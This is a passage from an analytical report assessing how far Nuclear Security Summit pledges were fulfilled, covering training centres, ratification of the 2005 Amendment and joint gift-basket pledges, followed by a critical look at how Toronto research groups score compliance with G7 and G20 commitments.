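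Kazakhstan is the oddest name in that group, given the lack of progress on its training centre. It presumably qualified through its September 2010 meeting on nuclear terrorism. South Korea's centre was not a listed pledge, so it presumably qualified through a similar meeting it hosted in June 2011. That explanation doesn't work for China and India, because a training centre was the only listed pledge each had.

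Italy and France show how little a training pledge could require. Italy promised to establish a school of nuclear security and met the pledge in April 2011 with a course at a physics institute in Trieste. France promised to add nuclear security to the curriculum of two training institutes. For one of them, the trackers cited a summer course on nuclear safety with a one-day track on security and nonproliferation.

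Moving China and India from "completed" to "in progress" would lower the completion rate for the 2010 pledges only slightly, from 80 to 77 percent. Neither government can fairly be called late, since neither had promised an opening date, but "in progress" describes their position in February 2012 better than "completed" does. Three months later Heyes, who had interviewed dozens of officials from about 20 governments and international bodies, put China, India and South Korea at the implementation stage. He counted Pakistan's centre, which was not among the 2010 pledges, as operating and delivering training.

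Later totals also mix centres that leaders promised at a summit with those that grew out of an older programme. According to the joint statement on training centres from the 2014 summit in The Hague, 12 states had established centres since 2010. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than twenty new centres as an accomplishment of the whole summit process. But the IAEA had been helping states set up support centres since 2007, and Heyes found that it already had six before the first summit and seven more planned.

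### What the centres do

The Chinese centre is the largest in the Asia-Pacific, with room to train 2,000 people a year. It has a live-fire range for guards, a mock bunker fitted with sensors, a test field for fences and cameras, and a laboratory that exposes security equipment to salt mist, sand and dust. Its first task is training China's own nuclear workforce. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, advises on the curriculum and trains its instructors.

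The centres in Japan and South Korea do more to serve other countries. The Japanese centre trains officials from countries that are new to nuclear power, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Bangladesh. It uses virtual reality and a training field with real fences and sensors. It also does research, for example on measuring the melted fuel at Fukushima. The South Korean academy runs five-day courses on security, accounting for nuclear material, and export controls, each at three levels.

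India's centre has the broadest scope. The Department of Atomic Energy (2024) lists five schools, only one of them for nuclear security. The others cover subjects such as advanced reactors and medical and industrial uses of radiation.

Trade was part of the centres' appeal for some governments. Constantin and colleagues note that a country which exports good security practice may also sell more reactors. Salisbury and Hobbs make a similar point about Japan, China and South Korea, which want to offer new nuclear states a full package of technology and training. Heyes goes further and asks whether some governments were using nuclear security as a cover for business. A commercial motive does not necessarily make the training worse, and it gives a government a reason to keep paying for it after the summits end.

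The evidence on whether the centres still work is uneven. RSIS (2019), a Singapore school of international studies, described the Japanese, Chinese and South Korean centres as offering training and other help to agencies elsewhere in Asia. In December 2018 an Indian member of parliament was still asking when his country's centre would "fully start". The Indian government said in 2024 that the first phase was complete and operational. In March 2025, fifteen years after India promised the centre, the head of the IAEA inaugurated a new building there, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *DG IAEA Inaugurates S N Bose Building* (2025).

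### Duplication, money and staff

Heyes's 2012 review was the most critical. He thought it premature to call any new body a centre of excellence, since that reputation normally follows a long period of good work, and wrote that the label suggested "nothing more than a political sound bite". His larger complaint was that the three main sponsors, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA, had each spent more effort on setting up their own centres than on coordinating with the other two. The Commission's programme, which also covers chemical and biological risks, reached more than 50 countries, many of which American programmes were also helping.

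Heyes blamed haste, saying that sponsors wanted centres open quickly and so planned little for the long term. His interviewees said the organisations had spent too little time on objectives, strategic plans and ways to measure success. Some thought a centre should meet its own country's needs before teaching foreigners.

Salisbury and Hobbs trace the problem to how the centres began. When the IAEA supports a new centre, it first assesses in detail what expertise the country lacks, then builds up local training, and later adds technical services. Critics of the Chinese, Japanese and South Korean centres argued that governments had set them up to have something to present at the summit, with little thought about need, overlap or how to sustain them. The criticism applies least to Japan, whose centre grew out of an existing one.

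The United Kingdom announced a nuclear centre of excellence in 2009, but the plan did not survive the change of government in 2010. Heyes took this as a sign that such centres are fragile until they have long-term funding and a track record. He thought a centre that combined security with safety and other nuclear work, as India's does, had a better chance of lasting, but that security could come second when money is short.

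Staffing is difficult to judge from outside. Constantin and colleagues describe the laboratories and courses at the three northeast Asian centres in detail but give no budgets or staff numbers. The Chinese and South Korean centres borrowed teachers, which suggests that expertise was scarcer than equipment, at least at first.

### Cooperation through the IAEA network

The IAEA set up a network of training and support centres in 2012, partly to reduce overlap. The size of its membership is uncertain. Salisbury and Hobbs give 58 institutions from 49 countries in 2014, while the joint statement from The Hague that year gives more than 100 members from 39 states.

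The network's work has been practical and slow. In their 2015 report on the gift baskets, Cann and colleagues describe its three working groups. One had drafted a sample curriculum and built a tool that mapped what each centre did. Another was collecting case studies of good practice, and the third was writing a user guide for the IAEA's information portal. So members were still learning about one another's courses two years after Heyes had warned about duplication.

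In October 2012 the Chinese, Japanese and South Korean centres formed a regional group within the network, which was to meet every four months alongside the wider network's meetings. Salisbury and Hobbs found staff keen to work together but little agreement at higher levels, which they put down to regional rivalries and territorial disputes. They also warned that centres like to advertise cooperation, so they may overstate how much is involved when a course has a few foreign participants. In 2017 Constantin and colleagues described the Japanese and South Korean centres as sharing course schedules and lecturers, and including China as the logical next step.

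The gift basket on training centres shows the same political limits. It had 24 signatories in Seoul and 31 in The Hague, and China and India signed neither version. (Salisbury and Hobbs say South Korea also stayed out in Seoul, but the changes that Cann and colleagues list between the two versions imply that it had signed.)

### Whether the training made sites safer

The usual evidence for the centres' effect is the number of people they have trained. By 2014 the Japanese centre claimed to have trained more than 1,500 experts from Japan and abroad. The South Korean academy planned to train 1,000 people a year. Salisbury and Hobbs accept that no single measure can be used to compare the centres, but conclude from figures like these that the centres were having "a real tangible impact" on capacity.

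That conclusion is reasonable if capacity means trained people, but the centres train few people relative to the need. The World Institute for Nuclear Security, which promotes good practice in the industry, estimated in 2013 that about 100,000 people in Asia and the Middle East had some responsibility for nuclear security. At their full planned rate of 3,000 people a year combined, the Chinese and South Korean centres would take more than thirty years to train each of them once, although other organisations also train many of them.

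Attendance figures also don't measure whether a guard or manager did anything differently afterwards. None of these reviews compares security at a nuclear site before and after its staff took a course. Such a study would be difficult because operators keep their weaknesses secret. Salisbury and Hobbs expected the same secrecy to hinder any scheme for centres to review one another's countries. Some simpler checks were also missing. Heyes's interviewees wanted examinations and accreditation, and in 2015 nuclear security training still had no internationally recognised accreditation standard. The Japanese centre did collect participants' opinions. After workshops in which professional actors performed a security incident, participants said the scene gave them a more realistic sense of the threat than lectures did.

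The nearest thing to evidence from real sites comes from Indonesia, which had not promised a centre in 2010. Its nuclear energy agency opened a centre for security culture, meaning the attitudes and habits of staff, in September 2014. The centre tried out a draft IAEA method for assessing that culture at the agency's own research reactors, and the results helped the IAEA revise its guidance. The trial tested the method, so we cannot tell from it whether security at the reactors improved.

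Defenders of the centres reply that training takes years to show results. A new centre has to train its own instructors before it can train others, and its students need time to reach positions where they can change how a site works. Salisbury and Hobbs, who are broadly sympathetic, thought the centres should build a record in training before being asked to shape policy. They expected demand for training to grow, since 33 of the 68 power reactors under construction worldwide in July 2015 were in East Asia.

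This was a good answer in 2012, when most of the centres were plans, and it was still reasonable for China in 2017, a year after its centre opened. It is weaker for Japan, whose centre had by then been running for more than six years. In 2017, Constantin and colleagues called the centres "a signal achievement" of the summits, but their evidence was again a description of facilities, courses and partners. More time would help only if someone had recorded how secure the sites were at the start, and the reviews mention no such record.

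## Treaty ratifications, joint pledges and what lasted after 2016

Treaty ratifications are easier to track than training courses because a country joins a treaty by depositing a formal document on a recorded date. Countries that never attended a Nuclear Security Summit deposit the same document, so researchers can compare them with the participants.

### The 2005 Amendment

The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material covered civilian nuclear material only during international transport. Its negotiators had also discussed protecting material inside each country but could not agree. In July 2005 the convention's members adopted an amendment to close that gap. Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch sherpa who contributed an essay to the 2018 report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, thinks the changes were so extensive that they created a new treaty.

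A country that ratifies the amendment must protect its nuclear facilities and its civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport. It must make the relevant offences punishable under its own law, and share information with other members and the IAEA about actual or imminent theft of material or sabotage of a site. The text also contains twelve principles, on subjects such as threat assessment, contingency planning and the duties of licence holders, which the negotiators copied from the IAEA's voluntary guidance.

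The obligation is still fairly weak. Military material, which makes up most of the world's stock, falls outside it, and nobody verifies compliance. Belgium declared on ratifying that it considers the twelve principles guidelines, not legal obligations in themselves. Members must also send the IAEA the laws that implement the treaty. Nederlof writes that only a small portion of the original convention's members had done so, and that the IAEA was reluctant to disclose how many.

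The amendment could take effect only when two-thirds of the convention's members had ratified it. By the end of March 2010, nearly five years after its adoption, 34 had done so. The IAEA counted 92 when Paraguay joined on 11 March 2016. Ten more countries joined over the next four weeks, three of them on 1 April, the closing day of the last summit.

Obama told the leaders in Washington that the amendment had enough ratifications (Davenport, *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone*, 2016), but he was slightly early. The White House's fact sheet for the summit, *Status of the 2005 Amendment* (2016), lists 102 of the 153 members as having deposited their ratifications by 1 April, with two more still needed. Those numbers conflict, because the required two-thirds of 153 is exactly 102. Deposit dates show 100 countries on that day, so most likely 102 had ratified at home and two had not yet deposited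 their documents. Nicaragua and Uruguay did so on 8 April, and the IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May* names Nicaragua as the 102nd.

Seven of the ten late arrivals had never taken part in a summit: Cameroon, Kuwait, the Marshall Islands, Montenegro, Nicaragua, Serbia and Uruguay. The other three were Azerbaijan, New Zealand and Pakistan. In their report that month, Cann and colleagues had identified Pakistan as the only participant that had taken no action on either of the main nuclear security treaties. Pakistan ratified the amendment on 24 March, a week before the leaders met.

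### Participants and other countries

The Arms Control Association's press release *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* (2018) lists the amendment's entry into force among the summits' chief accomplishments. The evidence for that is a chart by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, which shows 18 ratifications by summit participants before April 2010 and 30 afterwards, and 16 by other states before that date and 52 afterwards. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, a government register with every deposit date, gives the same four numbers up to July 2018, when the chart was published.

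Counting ratifications alone makes the outsiders look better, but there were many more of them. The table works out shares instead. It starts from the 156 members that Nederlof gives for the original convention in 2018 and assumes that all 53 participants were among them. (If one or two were not, the outsiders' 60 percent falls by about a point.)

| | 53 summit participants | Other members of the convention |
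|---|---|---|
| Ratified before April 2010 | 18 | 16 |
| Remaining | 35 | 87 |
| Of the remaining, ratified by 1 April 2016 | 29 (83%) | 37 (43%) |
| Of the remaining, ratified by mid-July 2018 | 30 (86%) | 52 (60%) |

By the end of the last summit, the participants were 40 points ahead of the countries outside the process. Not all of that lead can be credited to the summits, because the organisers did not choose the participants at random. Laura Holgate, the former American sherpa, writes in the same 2018 report that the invitations covered a range of regions, ideologies and experience with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Many of the invited countries already had reactors, regulators and lawyers who worked on the subject. Nauru and San Marino, which were not participants, have no nuclear industry and little reason to ratify quickly. Willingness to cooperate also affected who was invited.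 South Korea, for example, would invite Belarus only if it gave up its uranium.

The effect of this selection was visible before the first summit, when no leader had yet made a pledge. By April 2010, 34 percent of the future participants had ratified, against 16 percent of the other countries. Participants were also about twice as likely as the others to ratify during the summit years. This comparison is a crude test, since a group that has nearly all ratified cannot pull much further ahead, but it gives no sign that participation created the gap.

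The overall pace did not pick up much either. Countries deposited one ratification in 2005, then five, seven, nine and eleven over the next four years. From 2010 to 2015 they averaged 9.5 a year. The pace clearly rose only in early 2016, with twelve by 8 April.

Two things complicate that comparison in the summits' favour. Nine of the eleven ratifications in 2009 came after Obama's April speech in Prague, in which he promised a summit, so that year is a poor baseline. Five of those nine came from countries that later took part, including China and the United Arab Emirates. American officials also offered help to any country that needed it, whether or not it took part in the summits, and the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that his agency had worked hard in the last few years to bring countries in, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into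 force*. If the summits helped drive these efforts, they also deserve credit for some of the ratifications by countries that did not take part.

The clearest sign of the summits' influence is in the dates. Six of the 29 participants that ratified between April 2010 and April 2016 did so in the two weeks before a summit or on its opening day. They were Britain in 2010, Israel and Sweden in 2012, and the three latecomers of 2016. Those weeks make up less than 3 percent of the period, so chance would have produced about one. A summit evidently gave some governments a date to finish by, although they might have finished a few months later without it. (Britain's deposit on 8 April 2010, four days before the first summit, adds a twelfth item to the 2010 pledges finished before leaders met, which hardly changes the completion rate.)

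Summit deadlines did not always speed up national legislatures. The United States hosted two of the four summits and promised at the first, in 2010, to finish ratifying the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Congress was slow to pass the necessary legislation, and the United States did not deposit its instrument of ratification until 31 July 2015.

### Gift baskets in practice

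Gift baskets, the joint pledges that groups of countries issued from 2012 onwards, were much harder to check than treaty ratifications, which a country has either completed or not. They had no set format or reporting rules, and a country could start one on any subject if others would sign. By 2014, 46 of the 53 participants had signed at least one.

The most detailed check is a 2015 review by Cann and colleagues, which covered all fourteen baskets from the summit in The Hague and one from Seoul. They concluded that the more successful baskets named clear deliverables, while those with vague commitments and uncertain timetables did worse. The table lists five of the baskets.

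| Basket | Signatories | Promise | Position in March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forensics | 24 | Four shared tools for tracing the origin of seized material | All four delivered, including a glossary of over 300 terms |
| Model legislation | 29 | A kit to help countries write nuclear security laws | Complete, and over a dozen countries had asked for a review of their laws |
| Radiological security | 23 | Secure the most dangerous radioactive sources by 2016 | All had endorsed the IAEA's code of conduct, but not necessarily since signing |
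| Dense reactor fuel | 5 | Develop a fuel to replace highly enriched uranium | A fuel test had failed and smaller tests had to follow |
| Medical isotopes | 4 | Stop using highly enriched uranium in European production by 2015 | Belgium on schedule, the Netherlands not before 2017 |

The basket on medical isotopes doesn't fit the reviewers' conclusion well. In 2012 Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United States set themselves a specific goal and a deadline year. Hospitals use the isotope molybdenum-99 in millions of diagnostic procedures, and a Belgian and a Dutch plant together made about half the world's supply. The Dutch plant missed the deadline by at least two years. Campaigners at the University of Texas blamed its owner for refusing American money and technical help, while Dutch and American officials attributed the delay to technical problems. The signatories did not issue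 a new version of the pledge in 2014.

A precise promise makes both success and failure visible. A country could not be said to have missed the target of a basket that merely stressed the importance of a subject. Difficulty also matters. A few experts can write a glossary, whereas converting an isotope plant means changing an industrial process under regulators' supervision without interrupting the supply to patients. The successes in the 2015 review lean towards documents, workshops and websites, so some of the credit given to clear wording may belong to the easiness of the tasks.

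Basket membership also changed. Germany led a 2012 basket on radioactive sources that drew attention to their dangers, and the United States led the 2014 version, which added the 2016 deadline. Nine countries that had endorsed the first version, including Finland, Poland and Switzerland, did not endorse the second, and nine others joined. Cann and colleagues found no clear reasons for such changes across the baskets and thought they might simply reflect the ad hoc process. In this case, the new deadline may also have been a reason.

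Kutchesfahani and colleagues did not update this work in 2018. Their country profiles list the joint statements each government signed but, as they acknowledge, do not show how far it carried them out. The trackers therefore last checked the joint statements systematically a year before the final summit, where leaders issued more of them.

### The pledge on IAEA guidance

One basket was meant to outlive the summits. The three host countries, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, drafted it for the 2014 meeting, and 35 participants signed. They made four commitments:

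- to subscribe to the IAEA's statement of the essential elements of nuclear security;
- to meet the intent of its more detailed recommendations in their national systems;
- to keep improving through self-assessment and visits by foreign experts, and to act on the advice;
- to ensure that the people responsible for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent".

Each signatory was to take at least one further step before the 2016 summit. The *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, lists fourteen to choose from.

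IAEA guidance is voluntary, but a government can make it binding on its own nuclear operators by writing it into national regulations. In October 2014 the Dutch government asked the IAEA to circulate the text to all its members. It became Information Circular 869 (INFCIRC/869), and any member could then join by writing to the director general.

Almost no other countries joined the 2014 joint pledge at first. In March 2015 Cann and colleagues found that none had joined since the original 35, and that none of the 35 had reported to the IAEA on what it had done. The big gain came at the 2016 summit, when China and India joined. Both have nuclear weapons and large civilian programmes, and neither had signed in 2014. According to Holgate, little happened after that, although the United States repeatedly pressed important countries to announce at an IAEA meeting that December that they were joining.

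(Her total of 36 subscribers is hard to square with 35 original signatories plus China and India.)

The commitment to host foreign experts is the easiest of the four to count, because the IAEA runs the visits. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report 75 visits between 1996 and 2016, 27 of them from 2010 onwards. The rate rose only slightly, from about 3.4 a year before the summits to 3.9 during them. More requests were coming in by the end, with ten countries asking for a visit in 2017 or 2018, so the pledge may have had some delayed effect.

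### After the last summit

A week before the final summit, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) warned that countries could lose the habit of making regular pledges once the summits ended.

The leaders handed the work to five existing bodies and gave each an action plan: the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Partnership and the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. A contact group of former sherpas and other officials, open to countries that had not attended the summits, was to keep the network together.

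Russia was an obstacle to this arrangement. It had stayed away from the 2016 summit and declined to help write the action plans, but it held a strong position in some of the bodies that were supposed to carry them out. It had co-founded the Global Initiative with the United States, and it has a veto in the UN Security Council. Holgate lists "Russian efforts to undermine anything that could be seen as a Summit legacy" among the reasons for the disappointing results.

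Kutchesfahani and colleagues reported two years later on what the five bodies had done. The UN plan had called for a high-level meeting in 2017 to review the nuclear terrorism convention, and the UN held a meeting that December to mark the convention's tenth anniversary. Interpol was running three projects on smuggling. The IAEA had produced ten more online courses and adopted a new three-year plan. The Global Initiative had held more than ten exercises and workshops since the last summit. It had held eight in 2014 alone, according to Cann and colleagues, so its action plan does not seem to have increased its activity.

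The IAEA holds ministerial conferences on nuclear security roughly every three years, open to all its members. American diplomats spent months before the December 2016 conference trying to persuade governments to bring deliverables, as they had to the summits. Holgate, then the American ambassador to the IAEA, concedes that this goal "went largely unfulfilled". She also found the conference less ambitious than the previous one in 2013.

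Holgate rejects the obvious explanation, that what works among 50 governments fails among 170. She says the arguments in Vienna came from essentially the same countries that had been most active at the summits, and that they returned to old disputes over funding, military material and disarmament. If she is right, the summits had contained those disputes without settling them. Cann and colleagues offered another explanation in 2015, when they predicted that a conference held within a year of the last summit would struggle to attract new promises and that governments would use it to report on old ones.

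Funding was one of the old disputes. According to the 2018 report, the IAEA's regular budget for nuclear security was €5.4 million in 2016, while voluntary contributions came to €47.5 million, up from €18 million in 2011. The summits may well have helped raise those contributions, but about nine-tenths of the IAEA's nuclear security funding was still voluntary.

Almost two years after the last summit, Holgate said that momentum had "certainly slowed" and that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". She said some countries, including Jordan, Lithuania, Hungary and Argentina, had continued to give nuclear security priority. She did not specify which pledges or officials she meant. By then she was running NTI programmes that benefit from public concern about nuclear security, but she had also helped to design the summits, which gave her good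 reason to present them as a lasting success.

### Ratifications and conferences up to 2026

Countries kept ratifying the 2005 Amendment after the summits ended, but more slowly. After it secured enough ratifications in April 2016 to take effect, four more countries joined that year and eight in 2017. Since then, between one and five have joined each year. Part of the decline was unavoidable, because fewer than half as many countries had yet to join as in 2010. By the spring of 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 137 states as parties. Four summit participants ratified after the last summit (Thailand in 2018, the Philippines in 2021, Brazil in 2022 and South Africa in 2024), so Egypt and Malaysia were the only participants that had not.

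Many of these later ratifications came in September, when the IAEA holds its annual General Conference in Vienna. Of the 35 countries that joined after the amendment had reached its threshold, 13 deposited their documents in that month, compared with the three or so expected if the dates were spread evenly over the year. During the summit years, no summit participant ratified in September, though six other countries did. The conference, a meeting of officials, has apparently taken over some of the summits' role in prompting governments to act, at least for a step as simple as depositing a document.

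Direct help also continues. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the IAEA held a regional workshop in Zimbabwe in March 2023 to promote the amendment, and Zimbabwe joined that September, according to NTI's timeline. Belarus ratified it on the same day.

The treaty also required its members to hold a review conference five years after it took effect. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2019* (2019) describes how some governments hoped to use the conference to call regularly for high-level political attention. The conference was due in 2021 and met in March 2022. Brazil ratified the amendment that month, shortly before the conference opened. Hiroshima for Peace notes that the number of ratifications doubled that year, but only from two to four.

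There has been less activity on the joint pledges. One became an IAEA circular, INFCIRC/912, under which countries report on their efforts to reduce their use of highly enriched uranium. It had 21 participants by 2021, but none of the countries that Hiroshima for Peace surveys made a new submission that year.

NTI now does some of the tracking that the Arms Control Association and its partners did during the summits. It publishes an index comparing countries' nuclear security and, between editions, logs what governments have done. Its April 2024 log includes Palau and Zimbabwe ratifying the nuclear terrorism convention, Somalia and Togo joining the IAEA's database of trafficking incidents, and Russia submitting a declaration on its civilian nuclear material. These steps fall under treaties and IAEA arrangements that do not depend on summits. Like the 2018 report, the log cannot show which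 promises made in 2016 governments dropped.

The amendment allows another review conference only if a majority of members ask for it and at least five years have passed since the last one, so March 2027 at the earliest.

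## How G7 and G20 pledges are scored

G7 and G20 leaders make most of their promises jointly, so scorers must first decide what each promise required of each member. Two research groups at the University of Toronto, both directed by Professor John Kirton, do this every year. The G7 Research Group, founded in 1987, has published annual scores since 1996. The G20 Research Group adapted the G7 group's method for the first G20 leaders' summit, held in Washington in 2008.

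Scholars were scoring G7 promises before the Toronto reports began. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored the economic promises that G7 leaders made between 1975 and 1989. Ella Kokotsis, now the G7 Research Group's director of accountability, studied how far Canada and the United States kept their G7 promises on debt and the environment.

### From communiqué to score

The Rio de Janeiro summit of November 2024 shows how the method works. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, describe a procedure with these steps:

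1. Researchers go through the leaders' declaration and list every commitment. They define one as a discrete, specific, public and collectively agreed statement of intent to take future action towards an identified target. The Rio declaration had 174.
2. The team picks a few "priority" commitments to score, 13 in this case. The selection should reflect the breadth of the agenda and the host's priorities, and allow comparison with other summits. Each commitment must be measurable, and members must be able to comply with it to some degree within a year.
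3. For each chosen commitment, analysts write guidelines that define its terms, break it into parts and set out how much action earns each score.
4. An analyst searches government documents and news reports for what a member has done since the summit, lists the actions by date and gives a score.
5. The group averages the scores and publishes them twice, first in an interim report and then in a final one shortly before the next summit.

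A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for either failing to comply or doing the opposite of what it promised.

Scoring takes a lot of people. Wu and Kaur list 13 compliance directors, 13 lead analysts and about 125 other analysts, who scored 21 members on 13 commitments in a report of more than 1,500 pages. Volunteers produce the G7 reports without direct funding.

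The commitments are often looser than the definition suggests. One of the 13 begins "We recognize the need for", and in another, leaders emphasise the need for digital platforms to be transparent. The highest-scoring Rio commitment, at 93%, was a statement that the members "support" reliable and sustainable supply chains for the energy transition, and it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking it.

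The end date of the scoring period is also unclear. The cover of the final Rio report gives 5 November 2025, the introduction gives 20 August, and one passage in the web version still has the interim report's date of 31 May. The November date is probably right, since the American entry on fiscal policy cites an executive order of 15 October.

### Scoring the Rio fiscal pledge

At Rio the leaders promised that their fiscal policies would "safeguard fiscal sustainability and rebuild buffers", remain growth-friendly, and encourage public and private investment in reforms that raise productivity. The analysts divided this into five parts, with public and private investment counted separately. Their guidelines come to this:

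| Score | What a member had to do |
|---|---|
| +1 | Strong action on at least four of the five parts |
| 0 | Strong action on two or three parts, or moderate action on at least four |
| −1 | Strong or moderate action on only one part, or action directly against the pledge |

Moderate action includes "verbal affirmations" and taking part in meetings without agreeing meaningful reforms. A government could therefore earn a 0 by speaking in favour of four of the parts. A member that takes moderate action on two or three parts, and no other action, fits none of the table's rows.

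Fifteen members received +1 on the fiscal pledge. India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the African Union received 0, and the United States received −1. The average is (15 − 1) ÷ 21, or +0.67. To turn a score into a percentage, the group adds 1 and divides by 2, so −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. The average of +0.67 becomes 1.67 ÷ 2, or 83%.

The pledge contains no deficit target, debt ratio or date, and nearly every finance ministry would describe its own budget as sustainable and good for growth. The score therefore depends on how much relevant activity an analyst can find. The activity listed for Argentina, which received +1, includes a decree closing several public trust funds, agreements to settle debts between the national and provincial governments, a new loan from the International Monetary Fund, and a speech at a farm show in which the economy minister said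 the government would continue its plan to cut spending. Argentina may well have met the pledge, but its plan did not originate at the Rio summit.

Analysts applied the guidelines loosely when scoring the African Union. Wu and Kaur credit it with strong action on fiscal sustainability, based largely on meetings, strategy statements and a proposed development fund. Under the guidelines, attending a meeting is moderate action at most. The African Union still scored 0 because the analyst found nothing substantial on fiscal buffers or private investment.

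The American score changed the most. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur 2025), which covered the period to the end of May, gave the United States +1. On 4 July President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a package of tax cuts and spending changes that the Congressional Budget Office expected to add $3.3 trillion to the deficit by 2034. The analyst still found strong American action in every area of the pledge but lowered the score to −1 because of the bill's effect on the deficit.

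That conclusion makes economic sense, because one law of that size matters far more than the dozens of small savings on the same list. But it is hard to reach under the written rule, which reserves −1 for members that act against every part of the pledge except growth or act on only one part. Applying the guidelines literally would probably have given the United States 0 or +1 and raised the pledge's score from 83% to 86% or 88%.

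### What 70 percent means

Members averaged +0.28 (64%) in the interim Rio report and +0.40 (70%) in the final one. Of the 272 scores in the final report, 135 are +1 (full compliance), 112 are 0 (partial compliance) and 25 are −1 (no compliance). Members therefore complied fully in about half the cases, so the 70% is not the share of promises they kept.

A score of 50% can therefore mean that every member partly complied, or that half fully complied and half did not comply at all. The Rio commitment on humanitarian aid in Gaza and Lebanon was close to the first case. It scored 48%, with 16 of the 21 members receiving 0, two receiving +1 and three receiving −1. The G7's 2024 promise on finance for adapting to climate change scored exactly 50%, with six members at 0, Britain at +1 and the United States at −1 (Rudolph and MacKellar 2025, *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*).

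It is misleading to compare G20 scores with the completion rate for the 2010 house gifts, which was about 80% just before the Seoul summit, because the Toronto scale gives partial credit for pledges in progress and the house-gift trackers gave none. The same house gifts would score 89% on the Toronto scale, and the G20's Rio commitments would score only 50% on the trackers' stricter count.

The G7 usually scores higher than the G20. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) is the most recent G7 report and covers the year to 1 June 2026. The last column below is a count from the score tables.

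| Summit | Commitments found | Commitments scored | Interim score | Final score | Share of marks that were +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Apulia, June 2024 | 469 | 20 | 88% | 92% | 84% |
| G20 Rio, November 2024 | 174 | 13 | 64% | 70% | 50% |
| G7 Kananaskis, June 2025 | 148 | 20 | 75% | 80% | 66% |

Scores usually rise between the interim and final reports, by which time governments have had longer to act and analysts have had longer to search for evidence. The score for the Rio commitment on digital platforms rose from 55% to 79%, as eight members moved from partial to full compliance between the end of May and early November. Those members may have acted on platform transparency in those five months, or analysts may have found older material or read it more generously. The scores don't show which.

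The scores can show when a summit promise loses force after a large political change, such as a new government. The United States scored 95% on the Apulia commitments by December 2024 but only 75% by May 2025, four months after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. It scored 27% on the Rio commitments, the lowest of any member.

### Averages since 2008

*G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) reports average G20 compliance of 71%, based on 447 scored commitments from 2008 to 2024, about one in eight of those the leaders made. The G7 average over its whole history is 78%.

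The group has published two differing sets of averages for individual G20 summits. One is in the final Rio report, and the other is in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton 2025), which usually includes more commitments for each summit. The Rio report's average is higher for 13 of the 19 summits and lower for two. Its figures for the summits before Rio average about 76%, compared with 71% for Kirton's.

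The two averages differ most for the 2017 Hamburg summit, at 87% in the Rio report and 65% in Kirton. Kirton's figure covers 43 commitments. The Rio figure appears to cover 17, because every member's score is a multiple of one-seventeenth. If the 43 include those 17, the other 26 averaged about 50%. This suggests that the commitments chosen first can be much easier to meet than the rest, though at four summits the two averages are the same.

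The first grades for the Johannesburg summit of November 2025 measure what the leaders' declaration said, not what their governments did afterwards. Kaur and Wu (2025) give the summit 74% in *2025 G20 Johannesburg Summit Goals Set and Met*. Before the summit, analysts wrote 63 goals in the language of a communiqué, and afterwards they graded how closely the declaration matched them. The lowest grade, F, counts as 45%, so no summit can score below that. A goal calling for a binding treaty on plastic pollution received a D, or 55%, although the only passage the analysts quoted in response was about a UN water conference.

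Kirton's forecast for Johannesburg was gloomier. He counted 195 commitments, called 70% of them weak and expected members to deliver little before the next summit. The United States had boycotted the meeting, and very few commitments obliged anyone to monitor or report on progress. If scoring follows the Rio timetable, final compliance scores will appear shortly before the Miami summit in December 2026.

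### What goes with higher scores

Compliance varies by subject. Kirton's average is 81% for macroeconomic policy, based on 40 scored commitments, and 60% for crime and corruption, based on 16. Development has the most scored commitments, 61, and averages 68%. Regional security has only one, the Gaza and Lebanon commitment, so its 48% is weak evidence of compliance on the subject as a whole.

Members of the group have looked for features of a commitment, or of the way leaders handle it, that go with better scores. Kirton lists their findings:

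- On climate (55 scored commitments), Brittaney Warren found higher compliance where ministers met on the subject, where the text set a short deadline, and where it referred to the UN's climate body.
- On employment (30), Eisha Khan's list includes ministerial meetings, specific tools and follow-up.
- On energy (28), Kokotsis found that scores went up with strongly binding wording and with the number of energy commitments.
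- On reform of the international financial institutions (11), Maria Fernanda Erthal's factors include deadlines, specific wording and a summit host from the BRICS group of emerging economies.
- On infrastructure (9), Julia Tops found links to ministerial meetings and private sector participation.

These findings are plausible, and they agree with the experience of the Nuclear Security Summits, where clear deliverables and a date for the next meeting seemed to help. But Kirton's summary gives no effect sizes, so a reader cannot tell whether a deadline adds one point or 20. It is also hard to separate the effects of several factors with only nine or eleven commitments. And ministers tend to meet on subjects their governments already care about, and that interest would raise compliance even without a meeting.

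Kirton also asks whether leaders should make fewer promises. On balance he thinks the evidence favours "the more the merrier", and he points to macroeconomic policy, which has both the most commitments (530) and the highest compliance. His tables support this only weakly. Across the 19 subjects with scores, the correlation between the number of commitments and compliance is about 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That correlation depends on two subjects at opposite ends of the list. It falls to about 0.25 without regional security, which has only one score, and becomes slightly negative without macroeconomic policy as well.

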